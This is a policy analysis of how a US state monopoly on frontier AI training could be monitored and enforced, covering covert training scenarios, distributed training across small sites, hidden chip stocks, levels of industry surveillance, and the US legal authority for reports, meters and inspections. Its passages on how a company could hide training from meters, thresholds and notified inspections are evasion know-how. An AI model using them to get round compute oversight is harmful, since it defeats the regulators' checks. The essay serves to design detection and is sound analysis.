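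In case B, many employees might not realize anything was wrong. A technician can see that the chips are busy but not whether the job has a permit. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests letting staff see some of their employer's declarations in confidence and meet inspectors regularly. An engineer who knew the company had declared that a cluster was for inference could then recognize the lie.

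Subpoenas would be most useful for tracing spending. Investigators could demand invoices, payroll records and internal messages. Rahman expects hardware purchases worth hundreds of millions of dollars to be easy to spot when a private company makes them in a market economy. Barnett also recommends resident inspectors, modeled on those of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. An inspector who worked at Colossus 2 every day could question an unusual job within hours.

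None of this improves the readings. Reinforcement learning would still look like inference in an American data center, chip-hour accounts would still have wide margins of error, and secure meters inside chips would be years away. There may also be fewer potential witnesses as AI takes over more engineering work, though people still have to install and repair the machines.

### Training across distant sites

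A company could also try to spread a run over many sites, each too small to attract attention. Large developers already train across more than one data center. Scher and Thiergart note that Google did so for its first Gemini models, over its own fast connections. Newer methods need far less traffic between sites, because each site trains its own copy of the model for a while before the sites combine their results.

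Published runs using this family of methods are still well short of the frontier. The largest that Rahman found took 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about 200 times less than 10^26. He built a simulator to estimate larger runs in which every site has an ordinary internet connection and less computing power than 16 H100s. Under those conditions, a run of 10^26 FLOP would need $3.8 billion of hardware, and the resulting model would be only about as good as one from a conventional run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP. At the same prices, a single cluster of 3,900 H100s would cost about $200 million and could perform 10^26 FLOP within his two-year limit.

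Rahman extrapolates from experiments with much smaller models and at most 16 copies, so the exact loss of efficiency is uncertain. The limit of 16 H100s comes from an unusually strict treaty proposal, and the loss would probably be much smaller for larger sites, such as the seven sites of 5,000 H100s that could share a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP. Scher and Thiergart use an extra cost of 30% as an illustration for 20 sites of that size. An extra 30% would raise the cost of a $140 million illegal run to $182 million, which a company willing to spend $140 million could probably afford.

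Training spread across many sites is hard to see from above, but it leaves more witnesses. It also leaves more sales records, because it wastes computation and so requires more chips. An inspector who finds one site may find evidence of the others. Scher and Thiergart think watching data centers may be enough for domestic rules, but a chip registry would be more useful against this kind of run. Rahman also proposes that governments register clusters by memory as well as speed, since sites with more memory can train larger models. He estimates that this would raise the cost of a scattered run of 10^25 FLOP by roughly half.

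### Will monitoring get harder every year?

Barnett argues that governments are losing their ability to restrain AI and may not notice when they have lost it. Chips are spreading to more owners and countries, methods for decentralized training are improving, and companies are building models that could speed up AI research itself. Once a dangerous model exists, the government also has to control inference, and a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few. Because nobody knows when it will be too late to act, he wants governments to start tracking chips and protecting whistleblowers now.

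Falling compute needs are central to Barnett's argument. He cites estimates that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that takes 10^26 FLOP today would then take 10^25 in about two years at the low rate, or in less than seven months at the high rate. Satellites could easily miss the 5.5 MW site that a 90-day run of 10^25 FLOP needs. But the state program can use better algorithms too. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) separates an "access effect", through which smaller developers reach existing abilities, from a "performance effect", through which the largest investors reach new ones first. As training needs less compute, more developers can therefore reach any fixed level of ability, but they don't necessarily get closer to the leader.

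The best reply to Barnett is that if the monopoly exists to keep the state program ahead, the government can raise its limit as the frontier advances and look only for runs large enough to compete. Barnett acknowledges that most AI computing power is still in relatively few large data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten add that the government can track new chips from the factory however low the limit is, so the untracked chips would mostly be old ones that matter less each year.

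The size of that old stock is uncertain, but it is probably not huge. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI used public information alone to trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide to the companies that owned them. Governments with access to sales records should do better. *Introducing Plan A*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that the AI Futures Project, the group behind the plan, estimates the US and China together could track down 98.5% of existing chips. The group warns in its notes, *additional research for plan a*, that its modeling of covert projects is substantially uncertain.

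If one company held 1.5% of an American stock of 10 million H100-equivalents and kept it all hidden, it would have 150,000 H100-equivalents. At 40% utilization, these could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in 19 days and one of 10^27 FLOP in just over six months. A run of 5 × 10^27 FLOP, the size the trend predicts for the frontier at the end of 2026, would take more than two and a half years.

The reply is therefore strong if the aim is to stay ahead, but weak if it is to keep everyone else from ever building a model with a particular dangerous ability. For the second aim, the limit has to fall as algorithms improve instead of rising with the frontier, and the hidden chips become more useful every year. The reply also doesn't help much in case B, where the government already knows where the chips are.

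## What surveillance of industry would this require, and would US law allow it?

To find a forbidden training run at a known site, the government would need meters, records or people inside the building. It would learn much more about the company than whether the company was obeying the ban. Monitoring could stop at any of four levels, each adding to the one before.

| Level | Who has to report | Trade secrets exposed | What becomes detectable |
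|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ownership and capacity of sites and chips | Chip makers, sellers and owners, data center operators, utilities | Expansion plans, suppliers, sizes of orders | Case A (secret site), if chips are missing or a building is unregistered |
| 2. Customers and their chip-hours | Compute providers and resellers | Customer lists, research budgets, timing of large projects | Case C (rented chips), when an unknown customer orders a large cluster |
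| 3. Continuous power or telemetry readings | Site operators, who host the meters, and compute providers | How busy the chips are, when large jobs start and fail, possibly parts of a model's design | Most ordinary training in cases B (own known site) and C, but not its size or whether it has a permit |
| 4. Workload records and inspectors on site | The developers themselves | Code, training methods, data, product plans | Case B, and much of what level 3 misses in case C |

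Much of the information at level 1 is already partly public, because permits and satellite images reveal large sites. Level 2 would reveal a company's plans earlier. For example, a customer that triples its rented chips in March is probably preparing something for the summer, which would be useful information for its competitors.

Level 4 exposes the most, because an inspector who reruns part of a job needs the code, some of the data and a saved copy of the model. The training method alone can be very valuable. If methods become three times as efficient each year, as Rahman estimates, a company one year ahead needs only a third of the computation for the same result, which would save about $930 million on a $1.4 billion run of 10^27 FLOP.

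### The government would be inspecting its competitors

If the government had a monopoly on frontier training, it would inspect AI companies while running a program that could use their secrets. The Federal Aviation Administration, by contrast, inspects Boeing's factories but doesn't build airliners. AI companies could no longer train frontier models, but they would still develop better methods for small models and for inference, many of which would presumably also work in the government's program.

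Inspectors could leak companies' secrets unintentionally. Few people can read the logs of a large training job and judge whether its declared purpose is true, and the state program would want to employ most of them. An inspector on loan from the program for a month would return to it knowing how a company trains its models. Companies that expected this would have a reason to report as little as possible even if they were obeying the ban. Inspectors would then have trouble telling an honest company protecting its methods from one hiding a training run.

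Existing law gives companies' confidential information some protection. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority. Commerce said in the Federal Register that all submissions under its proposed 2024 reporting rule would be confidential under section 705(d) of the Defense Production Act. But that section lets the president release information if he decides that withholding it would harm the national defense. A president who considered the state program vital to national defense could use this exception to release information that would help it.

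The Supreme Court dealt with a similar conflict in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Pesticide makers had to give their test data to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which used it to evaluate competitors' products. The Court held that trade secrets are property, so the government could owe compensation if it had promised confidentiality and broken the promise. The government generally owed nothing for data that companies submitted after Congress had told them how the agency might use it. Congress could therefore set the terms for AI monitoring data in advance. If a law barred the state program from using the data, companies could enforce that promise in court. They would have little to claim if the law allowed such use.

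### Do the proposed safeguards work?

Proponents of monitoring would address these worries partly by setting the threshold so high that few companies have to report. Egan and Heim, for example, want a threshold that exempts developers who do no frontier work. If the threshold were 7,900 H100s per customer, enough to finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in a year, at most about 630 renters would be large enough to report.

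That number holds only if the legal limit stays where it is. If the government lowered the limit to 10^25 FLOP because better algorithms had made smaller runs dangerous, the trigger would fall to 790 chips and up to 6,300 renters could reach it. Thresholds can fall a long way. In March 2025 the Treasury ordered check cashers and similar businesses in 30 ZIP codes near the Mexican border to report cash transactions above $200, instead of the usual $10,000. A high threshold also doesn't protect the companies above it, which have the most valuable secrets.

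Another answer is that the government can collect readings that reveal no content. Egan and Heim write that monitoring customers' chip-hours requires no privacy trade-off, because the provider already has the figures. This is true for the provider, but the government doesn't have those figures yet, and it would be the competitor.

For level 3, Rahman and Tajdari describe their nine chip readings as "content-agnostic", since they include no parameters, training data or settings. But they also cite one team that worked out the structure of a neural network from the magnetic field around a chip's power cable, and another that identified which kind of model a chip was running with 87% to 93% accuracy. Neither team used the same readings as Rahman and Tajdari, who took theirs only once per second, so these results don't prove that the nine readings leak a model's design. They suggest, though,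 that more detailed measurements would reveal more, and inspectors would want more detail to catch disguised training.

A monitor could reduce the leak by analyzing the readings inside the building and sending out only the result. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier would suit this because it turns each window of readings into a single probability of training. They note that a regulator would choose a sensitive setting and accept more false alarms, while a compute provider would prefer fewer. False alarms affect secrecy as well as cost, because inspectors who follow one up may need to see the job's records, which moves the company from level 3 to level 4. With about 500 false alarms a year across 1,400 sites, an honest site would face such an inquiry about once every three years on average, though one whose lawful work resembled training would face many more.

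The remaining safeguard is for someone outside the state program to hold the records. Rahman and Tajdari quote a 2024 proposal by Heim and colleagues that would make compute providers "record keepers, verifiers, and, in some cases, even enforcers". This might work for a small developer that rents from a company with no models of its own. But Google also develops models, so it would be keeping records on its competitors, and in case B there is no outside provider to keep them.

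A separate inspectorate could cover both cases. It might hold the readings and release a site's records to investigators only after an alarm and with a judge's approval. The law could bar its staff from joining the state program for several years. This seems the most promising of the safeguards, but the inspectorate would have to compete with the state program for the same few experts. A president who could dismiss its head might also be able to make it share its information.

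### Bank reports pile up

In fiscal year 2023, FinCEN, the Treasury office that collects reports under the Bank Secrecy Act, received about 20.8 million reports of large cash transactions and 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity.

Investigators never look at most of the reports that banks file with the government. The Government Accountability Office found in 2024 that law enforcement agencies had opened only about 5% of the cash reports filed over the previous decade. In a survey of 19 banks by the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group, a median of 4% of suspicious activity reports led to any follow-up from law enforcement. The institute wants lighter rules, and its figure excludes cases in which investigators searched the database without contacting the bank. The reports are more useful once investigators have a suspect. Internal Revenue Service criminal investigators say that the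 main suspect already appeared in a bank report in about 87% of the cases they recommended for prosecution in fiscal years 2022 to 2024.

Compute providers would file far fewer reports than banks do. If they reported on 630 customers every month, the government would receive about 7,600 reports a year, few enough for a small office to read. Overreporting could still be a problem, depending on how the rule is written. Regulators punish banks for failing to report but hardly ever for reporting too much, so banks report doubtful cases to protect themselves. Compute providers would do the same if the law required them to report "suspicious" customers. A reporting threshold set at a fixed number of chip-hours would leave them less to guess about.

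Because of inflation, the banks' $10,000 threshold also now covers transactions of lower real value. It would be above $70,000 today if it had kept up with prices since the early 1970s. A fixed compute threshold would go out of date much faster, since the compute used in frontier training runs has been growing about fivefold a year.

### Chemical inspections protect trade secrets better

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets international inspectors into private factories that make or use certain chemicals. The inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague, which carries out about 240 industrial inspections worldwide in a normal year. American companies file declarations with the Commerce Department, whose staff escort the inspectors at their plants.

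Congress took care over trade secrets when it put the treaty into US law in 1998:

- If a company refuses a routine inspection, the government must get an administrative warrant from a judge.
- Staff of the EPA and the federal workplace safety agency may not accompany the inspectors, so other regulators can't use the visit to look for unrelated violations.
- Confidential business information is exempt from public records requests.
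- A company can sue the US government for damages if the inspectors leak its secrets.

All four rules could apply to AI monitoring with few changes. The second is the most useful model, because Congress could exclude the state program's employees from inspections in the same way.

But chemical inspectors have an easier job in two respects. Their employer doesn't sell chemicals, and they can often check a plant's declaration from its equipment, stock records and samples without learning the whole recipe. An inspector checking a training job's declared purpose may have to look at the method itself.

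Chemical plants get at least 48 hours' notice of a routine inspection, and many get 120 hours. A plant can't easily remove every trace of a forbidden chemical in that time, but a data center operator can stop a training job in minutes and start serving customers on the same chips. At Colossus 2, a run of 10^26 FLOP could start and finish within 120 hours. Inspections with that much notice would be of little use at level 4 unless meters or protected logs had been recording the site's activity all along.

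### The Defense Production Act expires on December 11

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, the law used for the 2023 reporting order, gives the government its broadest existing power to question American companies. It lets the president demand reports and sworn testimony from any person and inspect "books, records, and other writings, premises or property" (as quoted in the Federal Register). Read literally, this covers levels 1 and 2 and much of level 4.

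Commerce regularly uses this power. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tells the companies it surveys that section 705 requires them to answer. In a request to renew its clearance for these surveys, BIS expected 28,000 respondents to spend 8 to 14 hours each, or 308,000 hours a year. A quarterly form from 1,400 data centers, at 11 hours per form, would add about 62,000 hours a year, so Level 1 would be well within what the office already handles.

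The Act is in force, but only until December 11, 2026. It was due to expire on September 30, and a stopgap spending law extended it, according to the Congressional Record (2026). The president signed that law in early September, as GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports. A few provisions have no expiry date, but the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) does not list the survey power among them.

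A bill to extend the Act to September 2031 passed a House committee 41–0 in April but had no companion bill in the Senate by mid-August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Congress may well pass another extension, as it has done more than 50 times, but Taxpayers for Common Sense counts at least two lapses in the past 40 years, from October 1990 through August 1991 and from October through November 2025. The first lapse was long enough for three 90-day training runs. If a monitoring system depended on the Act, the government could lose its power to demand answers from companies because of an unrelated budget dispute.

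The Act's purpose sets a more basic limit. Section 705 covers information needed to administer or enforce the Act itself, including for studies of whether industry can supply the national defense, which is how Commerce justified its AI reports. Enforcing a training ban that Congress had passed in another law would be a different purpose, and companies would surely challenge the use of Section 705 for it. The government's argument would be stronger if it had used the Act to set up the state program, since the information would then help to administer the Act.

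### Emergency and export powers point abroad

Declaring an emergency would not give the government the missing authority. The main statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, lets the president demand records of transactions, but the threat must come largely from abroad and the transactions must involve some foreign interest. The act is the basis of the 2021 order on foreign cloud customers. The government might try to use it against an AI company with foreign shareholders, but would have little legal basis for doing so if the owners, chips and customers were all American.

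Export law has the same limitation, because it doesn't cover chip sales between American companies for use in the United States. It does give the Commerce Department strong powers to inspect records and question exporters, and it even treats showing controlled technology to a foreign employee in California as an export.

Congress would therefore have to pass a new law for most of the system. The law would need to permanently require registration of chips and sites, extend customer checks to Americans, and give the government the right to install meters and station inspectors. It could also limit sharing with the state program, which no existing statute does clearly enough.

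### How bitcoin miners stopped a survey

Legal authority is of little use if an agency skips the required procedure. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, a federal agency that wants to ask ten or more people the same questions normally has to invite public comments for 60 days, then for another 30, and get approval from the White House budget office. In an emergency, the agency can ask to skip the comment periods.

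In January 2024 the Energy Information Administration (EIA) requested emergency approval for a compulsory survey of cryptocurrency miners. It argued that a rising bitcoin price was encouraging more mining, which could strain the grid in cold weather. The Office of Management and Budget approved the request on January 26. On February 22 the mining company Riot Platforms and an industry group, the Texas Blockchain Council, sued in a federal court in Texas. The judge temporarily blocked the survey the next day because he thought the plaintiffs would probably succeed in showing that EIA had no real emergency. EIA settled on March 1, agreeing to destroy the answers it had already received and to start again with a public notice.

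The judge did not decide that EIA lacked the power to ask miners about their electricity, so the dispute is little evidence of whether a properly prepared survey would survive. It does show that a company can quickly stop a badly prepared one. BIS sent its compulsory survey to AI developers on the same day that the budget office approved EIA's, and BIS did collect answers, probably partly because it already had a standing clearance for industrial surveys, while EIA was asking for a new one.

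A government starting a monopoly would need to get its forms approved before it suspected anyone, because a 90-day training run could finish during the two comment periods. EIA seems to have learned this, since it began its planned 2026 data center survey with a public notice.

### Can companies refuse to hand over records?

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and often requires the government to get a warrant from a judge first. It protects companies as well as people, but companies get less protection when the government only wants routine reports.

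The leading case is *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), a challenge to the Bank Secrecy Act. The Supreme Court voted six to three to uphold the duty to keep records and report large cash transactions. It reasoned that companies have no absolute right to keep their affairs secret, and that the reports were limited and relevant to a lawful purpose. Two of the six justices warned that more extensive reports on people's personal finances could go too far. Chip-hours reveal little about anyone's private life, so reports at levels 1 and 2 would probably pass. A corporation also couldn't invoke the privilege against self-incrimination to avoid reporting an illegal run, since only individuals have that privilege.

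On-the-spot demands for records face stricter limits. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court considered an ordinance that required hotels to show their guest registers to any police officer who asked, and under which an owner who refused could be arrested. The Court struck it down by five votes to four because it gave hotels no chance to object to a neutral decision-maker before they complied. The Court left the duty to keep the registers in place. A compute provider would be in a similar position. Congress could require it to keep customer records and submit monthly totals, but an agent who demanded the entire customer file on the spot would usually have to let the provider go to a judge first. The delay need not ruin an investigation, because the Court also said that police may guard a register while they wait for a decision.

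The customer might object even if the provider did not. For decades, courts have applied the third-party doctrine, under which people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to a company. The Supreme Court has narrowed the doctrine twice for phone location data. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it held that police conduct a search when they obtain days or months of location records from a phone company. In *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on June 29, 2026, it extended that holding to about two hours of location data that a robbery suspect had agreed to share with Google, according to NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026).

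A developer's rental bill is very different from a record of a person's movements, and it is the provider's own business record, so the government could probably get it without a warrant. The code, data and logs that a developer stores on rented machines are a harder case. In *Chatrie*, the Supreme Court compared location data to emails, documents and photographs, which users reasonably regard as their own even when they are stored on Google's servers. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the result for a different reason, would have treated the location data as the suspect's own papers. Under either view, the government would have trouble arguing that a developer gave up its rights in its training code by renting chips from Amazon.

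The police in *Chatrie* started with every phone near a bank and narrowed the list to three names. The Court also did not decide whether a warrant for that kind of search can be valid. If courts gave workload records the same protection, searching every customer's records to find one forbidden run would raise the same question. According to NC Criminal Law, the decision casts serious doubt on the third-party doctrine for digital information in general, though that view may go too far for business records.

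### Satellites, thermal cameras and meters

The government doesn't need a warrant to photograph a factory from the air. After Dow Chemical refused a second inspection of its plant in Midland, Michigan, the EPA hired a photographer to fly over it with a mapping camera. In *Dow Chemical Co. v. United States* (1986), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that this was not a search, even though competitors could have learned trade secrets from such pictures. The Court added that using more sophisticated equipment that the public generally can't get, such as satellites, might require a warrant. Anyone can now buy sharp satellite images, so that caveat probably no longer covers commercial images, but it could still apply to those from spy satellites.

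The law on thermal images is slightly less certain. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), federal agents had used a thermal camera to detect heat from marijuana grow lamps inside a house. The Court held that this was a search because the agents had used a device not in general public use to learn about the inside of a home. It distinguished the Dow case because a factory lacks the special privacy of a home. Thermal imaging of a suspected data center is therefore probably lawful without a warrant, particularly if a commercial satellite takes the image.

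Power meters raise the hardest legal questions. In *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018), residents of an Illinois city objected to electricity meters that recorded their use every 15 minutes. The Seventh Circuit federal appeals court agreed that collecting these readings was a search, because they can reveal what people do at home. But it found the search reasonable because the city's utility collected the readings to modernize the grid, not to look for crimes. The court warned that it might decide differently if the readings were more frequent or police could get them more easily.

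A monitoring system for AI training would fail both of those conditions. The detector that Kimpson and colleagues tested needs at least two readings a second, 1,800 times as many as Naperville's meters took, and the system's purpose would be to catch violations. In the system's favor, a data center is not a home, and a company's interest in hiding its methods is commercial. No court seems to have decided how to weigh these considerations for a factory or a data center, so the legality of level 3 is less certain than that of the reports at levels 1 and 2.

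The meter's location also affects whether installing it counts as a search. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), the Supreme Court held that police conducted a search when they attached a tracking device to a suspect's car. Installing a meter on a company's own wiring without its consent would probably count as a search for the same reason. Putting the meter on the utility's side of the connection would avoid that intrusion, but the site's power-smoothing equipment could then hide the regular power swings that training produces.

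### Inspectors usually need a warrant, but an easy one to get

If a company refuses entry, inspectors normally need a warrant, as the Supreme Court held for workplace safety inspections in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978). A judge can issue one without any suspicion of that particular company if the site was chosen under a neutral plan, such as a random draw. This standard suits random chip audits and log checks.

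The Court has allowed inspections without a warrant in four "closely regulated" industries: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and scrapping cars. Even there, the inspections must serve a substantial government interest, surprise must be necessary, and the law must limit when inspectors come and what they look at. In *Patel* the Court refused to add hotels to the list, partly because running a hotel poses no clear and significant risk to the public. The government could argue that frontier training does pose such a risk, since that would be its reason for the monopoly. The companies could answer that the buildings the government wants to search serve customers lawfully, and that data centers have no long history of inspection.

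Congress could avoid much of this argument by requiring a license to operate a large cluster and making inspections a condition of the license, as it does for nuclear plants. A domestic version of Representative Foster's planned chip-licensing bill could be a starting point. A license would give inspectors regular access in case B, where they need it most, and at the compute providers in case C. The unlicensed owner of a secret site in case A would not have agreed to inspections, so inspectors would need an ordinary warrant. An unregistered building with a 55 MW load and rows of chillers would probably give a judge enough reason to grant one.
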